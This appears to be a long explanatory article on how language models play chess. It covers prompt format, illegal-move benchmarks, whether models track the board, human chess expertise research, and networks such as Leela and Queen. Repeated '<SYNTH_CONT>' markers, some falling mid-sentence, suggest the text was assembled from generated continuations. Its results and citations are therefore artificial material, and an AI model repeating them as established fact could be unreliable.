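- Different kinds of training data compete with each other, so the share of chess matters.

Chat training does not explain why the other companies' models played chess badly. Their completion versions played about as badly as their chat versions, so the models had little ability to lose.

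In a second round of experiments, which Willison summarises, Dynomight tested whether OpenAI's chat models still had the ability. Two changes to GPT-4o's prompt helped most. Dynomight included three examples, each with a game so far and a valid next move, and had the model repeat the entire game before adding its move. With enough work on the prompt, GPT-4o played almost as well as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. Giving it a list of the legal moves made its play worse. Dynomight also tried fine-tuning, or training the finished model a little further on chess examples, but Willison found those results less convincing than the prompting results.

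Three examples cannot teach a model to play chess, so GPT-4o must have had most of the ability already. This rules out the idea that chat training had erased it, and supports the weaker claim that the chat format fails to bring it out. The training-data explanation is also still possible, since Willison noted that no model from another company had yet shown any talent for chess. The experiments did not isolate the effect of architecture, and it is hard to distinguish competition between kinds of data from a shortage of chess data.

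It is less clear why repeating the game helps. Willison suggests that it lets the model reconstruct the position. It may also help because the model has just written a game record when it chooses its move, which puts it in nearly the same situation as a completion model with a PGN prompt. Having the model repeat the moves in plain English would help separate the two explanations, because that keeps the information but removes the familiar format.

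### Fine-tuning on different formats

*Fine-tuning is not sufficient for capability elicitation*, a study from a 2023–24 training programme for AI safety researchers, tested format in a more controlled way. It used a range of prompts to ask gpt-3.5-turbo, a chat model, for the next move in one position from each of about 6,800 games. Among prompts that nearly always produced a readable move, the share of illegal moves ranged from about 5% to just over 25%. Given a PGN header, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct made illegal moves about 0.1% of the time as White and 0.25% as Black.

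Some small prompt changes had large effects. Repeating the request for a move at the end of the message helped a great deal, while asking for play at a 2000 Elo level made almost no difference. Adding a line of sample outputs made the results much worse, the opposite of what Dynomight found. But Dynomight's examples paired a game with a valid reply, while this prompt listed three isolated moves, one of which, "aRxd3#", is not correct PGN notation.

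The researchers then fine-tuned a separate copy of the model for each prompt. If the prompts differed only in how well they brought out the same ability, a little training should have made the copies perform similarly. Copies that received the game as one block of text did perform similarly, and they often chose the same moves. Copies that received the same information as alternating messages, one move per message, remained clearly worse. None of the fine-tuned copies played legally as often as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, although more training might have closed the gap.

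The quality of the legal moves varied much less. With the best prompts, the researchers could not reliably distinguish gpt-3.5-turbo's moves from the completion model's. But they compared only positions where every version had found a legal move, which left out many of the hard ones.

Language models can also learn to play chess from formats other than PGN. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on FEN positions paired with the best move, and it reached a rating of 1788 against Stockfish. PGN probably worked so well for OpenAI's models because they had trained on so much of it.

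### Continuation and reasoning in newer models

Current chat models can also find a legal move by writing out an analysis before they answer. In the Lichess-scale ranking, GPT-6 Astra, which reasons about the position, has nearly the same illegal-move rate as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which has no reasoning mode.

Format still matters for reasoning models. In an earlier version of the *LLM CHESS* paper, Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues found that results varied widely with the format of the prompt and the conversation. For example, o4-mini blundered less when the prompt included the earlier moves.

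A model's chess ranking can depend heavily on the prompt. GPT-4o is rated well below a random player on the Lichess scale, where it has to answer in UCI notation. Dynomight's prompt made it nearly as good as a model that Acher rated at about 1750. Some of the difference may come from Dynomight's more generous retries, which would have prevented forfeits. But retries do not improve a model's legal moves, so the low rating must understate how well GPT-4o can play.

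### What one illegal-move rate can establish

A low rate of illegal moves is stronger evidence about a model than a high one. If a model plays thousands of legal moves in varied games under some prompt, it has some method that works for positions of that kind. A high rate may only mean that the prompt didn't get the model to use such a method. If errors were independent, gpt-3.5-turbo would have about a 13% chance of playing 40 legal moves in a row with the best prompt tested and a 0.001% chance with the worst. Someone who tested only the worst prompt could easily conclude that the model had not learned how the pieces move.

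The fine-tuning study also concludes that a model does not seem to form a mental picture of the board if the legality of its moves depends on whether the game arrives in one block or in separate messages. People who understand chess can play from almost any clear description of a game, because they turn it into the same picture.

That is good evidence against a board model that works equally well from any description, but weaker evidence that there is no internal board model at all, since a network could learn to track the board from PGN text and fail to do the same in a conversation. gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct could be such a case. It could also be looking up where each piece last moved, as the LessWrong commenter proposed. Its low illegal-move rate on ordinary games is consistent with both explanations.

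## Which step fails: reading the board, updating it or applying the rules

To play a legal move from a game record, a model has to represent the starting position, update it after every move, and work out which moves the rules permit in the resulting position. A mistake at any step can produce an illegal move, and the move alone is rarely enough to identify which step failed. After 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 d6 3.Bb5+, for example, a model could play the illegal reply ...Nf6 because it didn't update the board after White's last move, because it placed the bishop on c4 instead of b5, or because it had every piece on the right square but didn't apply the rule that a player must get out of check.

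Researchers can narrow down the cause of an illegal move by doing part of the work for the model. If they provide the current position as a FEN, the model doesn't have to update the board. Asking about the piece on one particular square also means it doesn't have to find a piece to move.

### Naming a piece and listing its moves

*ChessArena*, which is unrelated to the Chess Arena server, includes a test of this kind. The model receives a FEN and a square, names the piece there and lists its legal moves. In 56 of the 200 questions there are no legal moves to list, because the square is empty or holds a piece of the side not to move.

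In a separate test, each model chose a move in 1,000 positions, once from the FEN and once in "blindfold" mode, where it saw only the game's moves, sent as a conversation. The results below come from runs without a list of legal moves. The last four models reason before they answer.

| Model | Pieces named correctly | Listed moves that were legal | Legal choices from FEN | Legal choices from game record |
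|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 98.0% | 89.3% | 71.6% | 72.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 98.0% | 87.6% | 68.4% | 77.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 89.0% | 87.5% | 63.7% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 80.5% | 50.7% | 64.2% | 75.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100% | 99.2% | 82.5% | 44.6% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6 | 100% | 99.9% | 90.7% | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 98.5% | 85.5% | 68.7% |
| o3 | 98.5% | 98.5% | 98.0% | 86.9% |

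GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly always identified the piece on a square correctly, but 11% to 12% of the moves they listed for it were illegal. Some of these errors must therefore occur after the model identifies the piece. They may not all be errors in applying the rules, because a bishop's moves also depend on what stands in its way, and the model may have misread those squares. Much weaker models fail at the earlier step of reading the board. Qwen3-8B, with 8 billion parameters, identified only 36% of the pieces correctly.

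GPT-4.1 did worse when it had to choose a move itself. Unreadable answers explain part of the drop. In complete games under the same conditions, 18.4% of its attempts were illegal and another 9.8% contained no readable move. Unreadable answers probably matter even more for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which listed moves almost perfectly. In games without a list of legal moves, 38.5% of its attempts were unreadable and 9.2% were illegal.

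Qwen3-235B shows the opposite pattern. Only half of the moves it listed were legal, compared with 64% of the moves it chose. A model can evidently find a natural move without being able to work out every move a piece can make.

### Misreading a written position

*ChessQA* (Wen, Tang and Anderson, 2025) contains 3,500 chess questions, including 1,100 "structural" questions that test basic knowledge of the board and rules. The structural questions are split into 11 tasks of 100 each. Eight tasks give the model a single position and ask it, for example, to list every piece, find the piece giving check, or list all legal moves. The other three give it a FEN and a sequence of 1–5, 6–10 or 11–15 half-moves (a half-move is one move by one side) and ask for the resulting FEN. Answers must match exactly, so a single missing move or wrong counter makes an answer incorrect.

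OpenAI's GPT-5, with reasoning switched on, scored 97% on the structural questions, making about 33 errors. Even if all of those errors were in the 11–15 half-move task, the model would have answered about two thirds of that task correctly. Its accuracy across the three updating tasks together must have been at least about 89%. So it could update a position it had been given, at least over a short stretch of play.

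Two of GPT-5's wrong answers elsewhere in the benchmark show how reading and updating the board can go wrong. In one position, a row of the FEN is `p2bp1Np`, which puts a white knight on g6. GPT-5 placed it on f6, as if it had skipped the 1. It then described a skewer, an attack on a piece with a less valuable one behind it, that would have existed with the knight on f6, so it applied the concept correctly but to a misread board.

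In the other position, Black's best move was to move the knight from d7 to f6, blocking the white queen's diagonal from h4 to d8. GPT-5 rejected the move because it expected White to capture on d8 with the rook and later with the queen. The rook capture is possible because the knight has left d7, but the queen would have to pass through the knight on f6. Wen and colleagues classify this as a mistake about legality. The model could just as well have made an updating error, removing the knight from d7 without placing it on f6, so even a written explanation doesn't always identify the step that failed.

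To test how much misreading matters, the researchers added a list of every piece and its square to the prompt. The list only repeats information already in the FEN, but accuracy on the whole benchmark rose from 14.5% to 23.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and from 24.1% to 31.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The list gives away the answer to one of the 50 tasks, but that accounts for at most 2.9 percentage points of the gain. Most of the gain must have come from making the position easier to read.

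Models also misread positions more often when the pieces stand in unusual places. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, asked six models to evaluate pairs of equivalent positions. In one test they removed the pawns and rotated the board 180 degrees. Pawns are the only pieces that move in a fixed direction, so without them (and without castling) the rotation doesn't change which side is better. Yet the models' evaluations of the two positions were within three pawns' worth of each other in only 1.6% to 10.6% of the 500 pairs.

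Many of the answers described pieces that were not on the board. The six models were each given 500 rotated positions, and they declined to give an evaluation in 1,367 of the 3,000 answers, compared with 355 before rotation. In 818 answers the stated reason was that one side had more than one king, although every position had exactly one king of each colour. In 444 of the 500 rotated positions, the white king stood on one of the two ranks where Black's pieces start, and the models had probably seen few FENs like that.

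The models were more consistent when the board was mirrored from left to right than when it was rotated. DeepSeek Chat gave consistent evaluations for 76% of mirrored pairs and GPT-5.1 for 73%. Mirroring keeps the rows of the FEN in order, while rotation also reverses their order. The comparison is not exact, because the mirrored positions, unlike the rotated ones, had pawns and were less unusual to begin with. About 45% of the rotated pairs also lost castling rights, although Hu and colleagues kept only pairs that Stockfish evaluated almost equally.

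They also presented 500 impossible positions, such as boards with two white kings, no black king or a white pawn on the first rank. The models were supposed to reject them:

| Model | Impossible positions rejected |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 90.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.2% |
| Kimi K2 Turbo | 74.0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 44.2% |

Together, the models rejected 73% of the impossible positions, but they also declined to evaluate 46% of the legal rotated ones. A high rejection rate therefore doesn't show that a model checks positions against the rules, since the model may also reject legal positions that look unfamiliar. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the only one of the six models that reasoned before answering, so the results are weak evidence of how reasoning models read unusual boards.

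### Rebuilding the board from a game record

PGN2FEN, a benchmark that Aidan Cooper published in 2025, tests whether a model can update the board correctly over a whole game. The model receives the moves in PGN and has to write the FEN of the final position. Wen and colleagues cite the benchmark as evidence that models fail to reconstruct the board over long sequences.

*ChessArena* includes a similar test with 100 positions from blindfold games. DeepSeek-R1 reconstructed 5% of them correctly and Doubao-Seed-1.6 reconstructed 1%. Some of these failures had little to do with the pieces, because many answers gave the wrong move number, which is part of a FEN. Doubao-Seed-1.6 also tended to get stuck in loops. In one blindfold game, it moved a knight back and forth between f7 and h8 dozens of times in its reasoning.

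Counting only a perfect board as correct also makes small errors look large. If a model got each of the 64 squares right 95% of the time, independently, it would get the whole board right only 3.8% of the time (0.95⁶⁴). Choosing a legal move requires only the relevant part of the position, and both models did so in about 44% of blindfold positions, far more often than they could write out the whole board correctly.

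Counting correct squares has the opposite problem, since one misplaced piece can change almost all of a player's legal moves. In *Tracking World States with Language Models*, Harang, Naradowsky and colleagues (2025) give the example of a board that is correct except for a missing king. More than 98% of its squares are right, but the position makes no sense. They propose comparing the legal moves in the predicted and true positions.

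The position after 3.Bb5+ shows how this works. Black has six legal replies. Suppose a model reconstructs the board perfectly except that it puts the bishop on c4. Two squares are wrong, so the board is 97% accurate. But Black is no longer in check and has 32 legal moves, including the six that are legal in the true position. The comparison gives two scores:

- Precision is the share of moves allowed by the predicted board that are legal on the true one. Here it is 6/32, or 19%.
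- Recall is the share of truly legal moves that the predicted board also allows. Here it is 6/6, or 100%.

The full measure compares positions over several moves. To calculate precision, a program plays m random legal moves from the predicted position and checks whether the same sequence is legal from the true one. If a share p of moves remains legal at every step, the score is pᵐ. As m grows, whole sequences soon almost never stay legal, so estimating the score directly takes exponentially more samples. Harang and colleagues instead estimate the chance of staying legal at each step and multiply the results.

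GPT-4o received the opening moves of 10,000 Lichess games, cut off after 5 to 50 moves, and had to produce the FEN. With sequences of four moves, the average score fell from about 0.6 for the shortest games to 0.015 for the longest. If the errors were spread evenly over the four moves, the share of moves remaining legal at each step fell from about 88% to 35%. The paper also states that the chance of a legal next move stayed near one, which is hard to reconcile with a score of 0.015 unless most sequences failed after their first move.

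The decline is strong evidence that GPT-4o could not write down the board after a long game, but weaker evidence that it had no record of the board, because writing a FEN is a separate skill from tracking the board. Harang and colleagues make the same point, and add that the wording of the prompt can change the result substantially.

In *ChessArena*'s blindfold test, models choose a move and don't have to write a FEN. The results split the models into two groups. All four reasoning models did worse when given only the game record, and Doubao-Seed-1.6's share of legal choices fell from 91% to 44%. The positions were the same, so the difference comes from having to reconstruct the board. DeepSeek-R1 also tended to fail later in the game, after an average of 112 conversation turns, compared with 72 for its legal choices.

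The four models without reasoning did slightly better from the game record than from the FEN, and the length of the conversation made little difference. Both results would be surprising if the models were rebuilding the whole board. The researchers found that GPT-4.1, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3 mostly took a shortcut. For example, after moving a bishop from f1 to h3, GPT-4.1 moved it again, from h3 to e6. This resembles the look-up that a LessWrong commenter had suggested for ChatGPT, and it can produce many legal moves without a record of the whole board.

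### Long games and crowded boards

A common explanation for illegal moves is that models lose track of the game as it grows longer. In the *ChessArena* competition, illegal moves became less common as games went on. They made up 5.38% of attempts in the first 40 moves and 1.90% between moves 80 and 120. The number of pieces had a similar effect:

| Pieces on the board | Illegal moves per attempt |
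|---|---|
| More than 24 | 5.48% |
| 12 to 24 | 3.09% |
| Fewer than 12 | 1.60% |

Fewer pieces make a FEN easier to read and leave fewer obstacles and pins to consider. Illegal moves were also most common (4.83%) when a player had more than 30 legal moves. However, the rate was higher with up to 10 legal moves (2.73%) than with 10 to 20 (2.09%). Players with few legal moves are often in check, where many natural moves are illegal.

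These figures don't rule out the usual explanation, because most of the games didn't test it. Outside blindfold mode, the models received a new FEN every turn, so they had nothing to remember. Most of them also received a list of legal moves. Models that often played illegal moves forfeited early, so those still playing at move 100 were a more reliable group than those playing at move 10.

The results for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 show that game length matters when the model has to reconstruct the board. When the prompt supplies the board, a crowded position causes more difficulty than a long game. Averaging over both kinds of game would hide these opposite trends.

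### What a list of legal moves can show

In one *ChessArena* experiment with 1,000 positions, GPT-4.1 chose a legal move 68.4% of the time when given only a FEN, and 98.2% of the time when also given a list of legal moves. This improvement doesn't establish that the model knew the board and failed only to apply the rules, because it could pick a move from the list without reading the board.

But making the list of legal moves requires reading the position and applying the rules, and in blindfold mode it also requires updating the board. A model can copy an entry without knowing where any piece stands, so the list would help a model that misread the FEN just as much as one that forgot how bishops move. The list also reveals part of the board. An entry such as f3g5 shows that the side to move has a piece on f3 and none on g5.

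Giving the model the game record instead of the list is more informative. Adding the moves in PGN notation raised GPT-4.1's legality from 68.4% to 75.4%, although the FEN already described the position completely. The model may have been failing to extract something from the FEN, or the familiar format may have made a plausible next move easier to predict, as it did for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct.

The list can also change how a model chooses its move, so the conditions with and without it differ in more than the information they provide. Some models skipped their analysis when given the list. GPT-4.1 solved 7.2% of chess puzzles with the list and 15.9% without it, and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 14.0% with it and 19.9% without it.

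A better experiment would give the model the game record first, then add the FEN, then a plain list of the pieces, and finally the squares each piece attacks. If the model made fewer illegal moves after one of these additions, that would suggest it had been failing at the step the new information replaces. Illegal moves that remained after the model had correctly named every piece on the board would be the best evidence that it has trouble applying the rules.

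### Do illegal moves show that there is no world model?

In August 2025, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in *GPT-5 overdue overhyped and underwhelming* that GPT-5 still had the problems he had described in a June critique about chess and world models. Mathieu Acher had confirmed that the model still struggled to follow the rules of chess, and a Tufts University professor had sent Marcus an example of it getting lost while discussing a simple chess problem.

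One argument is that illegal moves show that language models lack a world model, because a system that keeps an accurate record of the board and knows how the pieces move has no reason to play one. Language models can recite the rules, which appear many times in their training data along with large numbers of games. If they still break the rules, they must be imitating the text of chess games without representing the game itself. On this view, chess should also be an easy case, because the board is small, the rules never change and examples are plentiful, so a system that doesn't form a world model of chess is unlikely to form one of a more complicated subject.

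jonathan (2026), in *Frontier LLMs Fail to Maintain an Internal Model*, a blog post with a summary written by Claude, makes a more specific claim about the cause. It attributes illegal moves to a failure to preserve the state of the game. The benchmark it discusses can't confirm this, since a coherence score records that illegal moves happened and not why.

The main objection to inferring a wrong board from an illegal move is that a legal move also requires applying the rules correctly, so a model may have the right board and misapply a rule. GPT-4.1's lists of moves suggest that this happens, as do probing experiments in which models played illegal moves even though their activations encoded the correct board.

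Marcus could reply that a world model of chess has to include the rules as well as the positions of the pieces. On that definition, a language model that tracks where the bishop is but not that it gives check has an incomplete world model, and an illegal move reveals a defect in it, whichever step failed. The illegal move still doesn't show that the language model has no world model at all. GPT-5 answered 97% of the structural questions correctly, including most of those that required it to update a position. It may have done so by writing out the board in its reasoning, which would put a record of the game outside the network's activations.

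The available tests don't support a single cause for all models. Qwen3-8B often failed to read the position at all. GPT-4.1 could usually name a piece from a FEN but made mistakes about where the piece could move. DeepSeek-R1 and Doubao-Seed-1.6 handled both tasks almost perfectly and failed mainly when they had to reconstruct a long game. These two models fit jonathan's explanation best. GPT-4.1 fits it poorly, since it played no more illegal moves without a FEN than with one.

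The rotated boards are better evidence for Marcus's view than illegal moves are. Someone who can picture a chess position does not see a second king when the board is rotated. The models' answers depended on how familiar the written position looked, as we would expect if they were matching patterns. Newer reasoning models make few illegal moves, but that isn't evidence that they read every legal position equally well unless they also pass this test.

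## Recognition and search in expert chess

Since the 1940s, psychologists have explained the skill of human chess masters as something like pattern matching, a term people usually mean as a criticism when they apply it to a language model's chess. On this account, a master recognises familiar arrangements of pieces, and each arrangement brings a few promising moves to mind. Masters also know where every piece stands, so relying on patterns doesn't rule out having a record of the board.

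### What masters remember

In work published in 1946, the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked players of different strengths to think aloud while they chose a move. *Perception in Chess* (Chase and Simon, 1973) reports that he found masters looked about as far ahead as weaker players and considered about as many moves, or perhaps fewer, but the moves they considered were better. Weaker players spent much of their time on bad moves.

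In a memory test, masters who saw a position for five seconds could typically put 23 or 24 of its 25 pieces back on the right squares, and players below master level did much worse. The masters lost this advantage when the pieces stood on random squares, so better general memory could not explain it.

Chase and Simon repeated the test with a master, a strong amateur (Class A) and a beginner:

| | Master | Class A player | Beginner |
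|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces recalled from middlegames (24–26 on the board) | 16 | 8 | 4 |
| Pieces recalled from endgames (12–15 on the board) | 8 | 7 | 4 |
| Average size of the first group recalled, middlegames | 3.8 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| Average number of groups recalled, middlegames | 7.7 | 5.7 | 5.3 |

On shuffled boards, all three players recalled fewer pieces than the beginner recalled from real positions. The master's score of 16 is well below de Groot's figures, probably because some of the positions came from the middle of an exchange of pieces. On nine calmer positions, the master recalled 81% of the pieces, the Class A player 49% and the beginner 33%. The master recognised the game in four of the nine but recalled those positions hardly any better than the rest (83% against 79%), so remembering whole games does not explain the result.

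The groups in the table are based on the players' pauses. Pieces that a player put down within two seconds of each other often defended each other, stood on neighbouring squares or had the same colour. Pieces separated by a longer pause were related about as often as chance would predict. Chase and Simon concluded that each group was a chunk, a familiar set of pieces stored in memory as one unit. More than three quarters of the master's chunks were pawn chains, castled king positions or clusters of pieces of one colour.

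If short-term memory holds a fixed number of chunks, a master should remember larger chunks than weaker players do, but not more of them. This master remembered more chunks as well as larger ones. Chase and Simon suggested that the master might organise chunks into larger structures, or might fill gaps by working out where pieces ought to be. They tested only one player at each level, so they could not tell which explanation was right.

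### From chunks to templates

A 1973 computer simulation by Simon and Gilmartin led to an estimate that an expert needs 10,000 to 100,000 chunks, and the usual figure is 50,000. The psychologist Dennis Holding thought this was too high, because one chunk could represent the same arrangement anywhere on the board. Gobet and Simon (1998), in *Pattern Recognition Makes Search Possible*, replied that chunks include the squares on which the pieces stand, so a player needs a separate chunk for the same arrangement on different squares. Players also recall positions less well when they are mirrored.

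It is therefore normal for people who can certainly represent a board to depend somewhat on familiar orientations. This doesn't excuse the errors of language models that reported extra kings on rotated boards, because the models were given the position in the prompt, while the human players were recalling one they had seen for a few seconds.

Gobet and Simon accepted two of Holding's other criticisms. The original theory assumed that storing a new chunk in long-term memory takes about eight seconds, which is too slow to explain how well masters remember a position after an interruption. Its chunks of at most six or seven pieces were also too small, partly because players in the experiment could pick up only a handful of pieces at a time. When masters and grandmasters rebuilt positions on a computer instead, their chunks averaged up to 17 pieces.

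Their revised theory adds templates, which are larger patterns with slots for details that vary. A chunk that a player meets often can develop into a template. A template for a common opening might include the pawn structure and the castled kings, with a slot for the square of one bishop. Filling a slot takes much less time than learning a new chunk. It also lets a player combine a familiar pattern with new details to represent a position that nobody has played before.

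Experts keep a small advantage even on shuffled boards. *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill* (Gobet and Simon, 1996) reports that the strongest group recalled more pieces from random positions than the weakest in 12 of 13 experiments, the exception being Chase and Simon's. If skill made no difference, a result at least this lopsided would occur only 0.17% of the time. The advantage is roughly one extra piece for every 400 Elo points, compared with five on real positions. Masters did not seem to be guessing more, since they put no more pieces on wrong squares than weaker players did. The most likely explanation is that players who know more chunks find more of them on a random board by chance.

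Chess skill takes more than a good memory for positions, so explaining what players remember is not enough to explain how they choose a move. *In Search of Templates* (Gobet and Jackson, 2001) describes two people who knew almost nothing about chess and practised memorising positions over 15 sessions. Their recall improved and their chunks grew, quickly at first and then more slowly, as template theory predicts.

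### The case for search

Holding proposed an alternative, the SEEK (search, evaluation and knowledge) theory. In this theory, a player chooses a move by looking ahead and judging the positions that could result, and general knowledge guides both steps. Recognising a pattern on the current board can suggest a first move, but Holding argued that it could not explain the analysis that follows.

In a 1982 experiment that seemed to support this view, Holding and Reynolds showed players random positions for a few seconds and later asked them to find the best move. Stronger players did not recall the positions better, but they searched them more effectively. Since the positions contained few familiar patterns, recognition did not seem to explain their advantage.

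Gobet and Simon answered that players recognise patterns throughout a search, including in positions they only imagine. They quote a 1973 account by Chase and Simon, in which the player makes a move in the "mind's eye" and updates an internal representation of the position. The new position contains new patterns, which suggest further moves, and the cycle repeats.

After 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 d6 3.Bb5+, for example, Black recognises the check and thinks of blocking it with ...c6. On the imagined board, the pawn on c6 attacks the bishop on b5, a familiar situation that leads Black to expect a retreat to a4. A player who forgot to move the pawn in the imagined position would not see the attack.

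This reply explains how recognition could help in the 1982 experiment, but it also makes the theory harder to test, because whenever stronger players search better, a defender can say that they recognised something later in the search. The two theories disagree less about search than Holding claimed. Gobet and Simon accept that stronger players look slightly further ahead on average, though they don't consider more alternatives. Their main complaint about SEEK is that it never specifies how a player decides which moves to search.

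Recognition may help people follow the rules as well as find good moves. In *Checking chess checks with chunks*, Smith, Gobet and Lane used CHREST, a computer program that implements template theory, to model how people notice that a king is in check. With certain assumptions, the program reproduced human results on simple positions. This is some evidence that people can detect a check by recognising it, without tracing the path of every enemy piece.

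### Playing with little time

Fast games offer another way to separate recognition from search, because they leave little time to calculate. *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance* (Burns, 2004) compared players' ratings with their results in blitz tournaments, where each player has about five minutes for the whole game. Blitz results accounted for up to 81% of the variation in ratings, so players who are strong in slow games are evidently also strong when they have less than 5% of the time.

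In *The effects of time pressure on chess skill*, van Harreveld, Wagenmakers and van der Maas (2007) studied online games and world championship matches and found that rating differences predicted results less well in faster games. If strong players owed their advantage entirely to fast recognition, having less time should not have reduced it. Slow calculation therefore seems to matter at least as much to strong players as to weak ones.

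The two findings are compatible, because a high correlation means that players rank in much the same order in fast and slow games, not that they play equally well in both. Neither study separates recognition from search cleanly, because blitz players can still calculate a few moves ahead, and time pressure also causes blunders that make results less predictable. Gobet and Simon take a similar middle position, arguing that recognition is enough for a reasonable game of speed chess, while professional play also requires search and careful evaluation.

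### When a familiar pattern misleads

Recognition can also prevent a player from finding the best move. Gobet and Simon cite a 1990 study by Saariluoma in which players tended to choose a long, well-known route to checkmate when a shorter but unusual one was available. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect, after a German word for a mental set.

Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Why good thoughts block better ones*, used eye tracking to investigate why expert players miss a better solution after finding a familiar one. They gave the players a position with a familiar winning sequence and a shorter, less familiar one. After finding the familiar solution, the players said they were looking for a better one, but their eyes kept returning to the squares involved in the first. When a small change to the position removed the familiar solution, similar players could find the shorter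 one. The first group had the ability to find it too, but the familiar pattern kept drawing their attention away from it.

Unlike a language model's illegal ...Nf6 in reply to a check, the players' mistake was a legal move that won, just more slowly than necessary. The familiar pattern affected which solution they looked for, but they still knew where the pieces were.

But the experiment was very unlikely to produce illegal moves, because the researchers chose a position in which the familiar solution worked. It shows that people can follow a habit while keeping track of the board, but it doesn't rule out that habits sometimes lead them to break the rules. People do sometimes play illegal moves, particularly when they cannot see the board.

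### A program that plays by recognition

In 1994 Gobet and Jansen turned the chunking theory into a chess program called CHUMP, built on CHREST. It learned patterns of pieces from games, along with the moves players made when those patterns appeared. To choose a move, CHUMP simulated eye movements across the position to find patterns it had learned. It then retrieved the moves linked to those patterns and favored the move linked to the most patterns. Gobet and Jansen tested it on games by the world champion Mikhail Tal and on endings with a queen against a rook, and its performance improved with learning in every test.

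The rules of chess influence CHUMP's learning only through the simulated eye movements. Most of its information about legality therefore comes from the moves it learned, which were legal when someone played them. This information is incomplete because a pattern may cover only part of the board. A knight move linked to a pattern on one side of the board would be illegal if a bishop outside the pattern pinned the knight to its king.

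### Grandmaster ratings without search

Neural networks take recognition much further. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on positions from 10 million games. Stockfish had estimated the chance of winning after every legal move in each position, which produced 15.3 billion examples. The largest network, with 270 million parameters, learned to predict these estimates from a FEN and a move.

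To play, the program asks the network to score each legal move and chooses the highest:

chosen move = the legal move *a* with the largest Q(*s*, *a*)

Here *s* is the position and Q is the predicted chance of winning. The program does not examine replies or further moves. In blitz games on Lichess, it reached a rating of 2895 against humans, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap, including that people resign lost positions and that programs may punish tactical mistakes more severely.

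Storing positions cannot explain this strength, because the network solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles and only 1.33% of their starting positions had appeared in its training data. The program did get some help from separate code that checked for draws by repetition, and from Stockfish, which sometimes chose between moves when the game was already practically won.

Ordinary code also supplied the legal moves, so the transformer could not choose an illegal one. It received the current position every turn and had no board to update. gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which solved 66.5% of the same puzzles, had a harder task because it received only the moves of a game and had to produce a legal move by itself. This difference matters when comparing its lower score with the transformer's. The transformer's rating is good evidence that a network can evaluate positions without explicit search, but it does not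 show whether a network can learn to track them.

### Looking ahead inside a network

A neural network may look ahead even when the program running it does not search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) investigated this in Leela Chess Zero, a strong engine that normally combines a neural network with search. They studied the network alone, using 22,500 puzzles that it could solve but a weaker version could not. The network processes the board as 64 squares.

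For each puzzle, they altered the position slightly so that the winning move worked less well. They then copied the network's activations for one square from the altered position into the same square as the network processed the original. If the network's confidence in the right move fell, that square must have held information the network was using.

Copying the activations for the square where the player's *next* move would land had an unusually large effect. In one middle layer, it lowered the odds of the correct move enough to reduce a 50% probability to 13%, while the largest effect among 61 other squares would have reduced it only to about 37%. A simple classifier could also identify that future move from the activations with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% using activations from an untrained network. The network was therefore using information about a later move, from a position not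 yet on the board.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found weaker signs of look-ahead as far as the seventh half-move. The network also seemed to consider more than one line, since disrupting the squares of one winning sequence often made it switch to another. Both studies used puzzles that reward calculation, so they don't show how often the network looks ahead in ordinary positions.

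Leela is also prone to something like the Einstellung effect. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, examined which move the network would choose if its processing stopped at each layer. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, the winning move was the top choice at an intermediate layer but not in the final output. Most of these solutions involved a sacrifice, and the network usually replaced them with a quiet move. When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the activations to weaken the network's preference for safe play, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles.

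The human players' first idea kept them from finding the better one, whereas Leela computed the better move and then overrode it. A bad move therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a player lacked the information to find a good one.

Leela's failures were always legal because its final stage sets the probability of every illegal move to zero, so the legality of its output is not evidence of what the network learned. The network has nevertheless learned a good deal about how pieces move. Jenner and colleagues found evidence of this in 78 components that connect squares a knight, bishop or rook could move between. The network learned this with help from its input, which already indicates for each square which other squares some piece could reach from it.

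### Queen

In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (October 2026) presented Queen, the most direct combination of a chess network and a language model. Queen connects a newer Leela network to a general-purpose language model with 3 billion parameters. The Leela network takes the position as a FEN, and the language model has access to Leela's activations while it writes an analysis and names a move.

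The language model first had to learn to use those activations. Its training began with questions about where the pieces stand and then moved on to legal moves, captures and checks. Later questions were about the board after a given sequence of one to eight moves. Leela received only the original position, so the rest of the system had to update it. On new examples, the system answered 99.97% of questions about piece locations correctly, both before and after such a sequence. For questions about moves and attacks, accuracy was 99.0% before and 96.1% after.

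Bhaskar and colleagues next trained the model on explanations from GPT-5.6-Sol, after removing any that recommended illegal or bad moves. The resulting model had a rating of 1782 and still suggested some illegal moves. Over seven further rounds, the model analysed the positions its candidate moves would lead to, and the researchers trained it on the combined analyses when these improved its play. Its rating rose to 2697, close to the Lichess blitz rating of a typical grandmaster (2730). Chase and Simon thought something similar happens in people, as years of practice turn slow reasoning into fast perception.

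Queen's ability to play legal moves was mostly learned. It was trained on examples that taught the rules, and illegal moves were removed from the explanations, but the paper describes no filter on the moves it plays. The language model writes the move itself and does not simply copy Leela's choice, disagreeing with Leela 53.8% of the time in 1,000 positions with at least five good moves.

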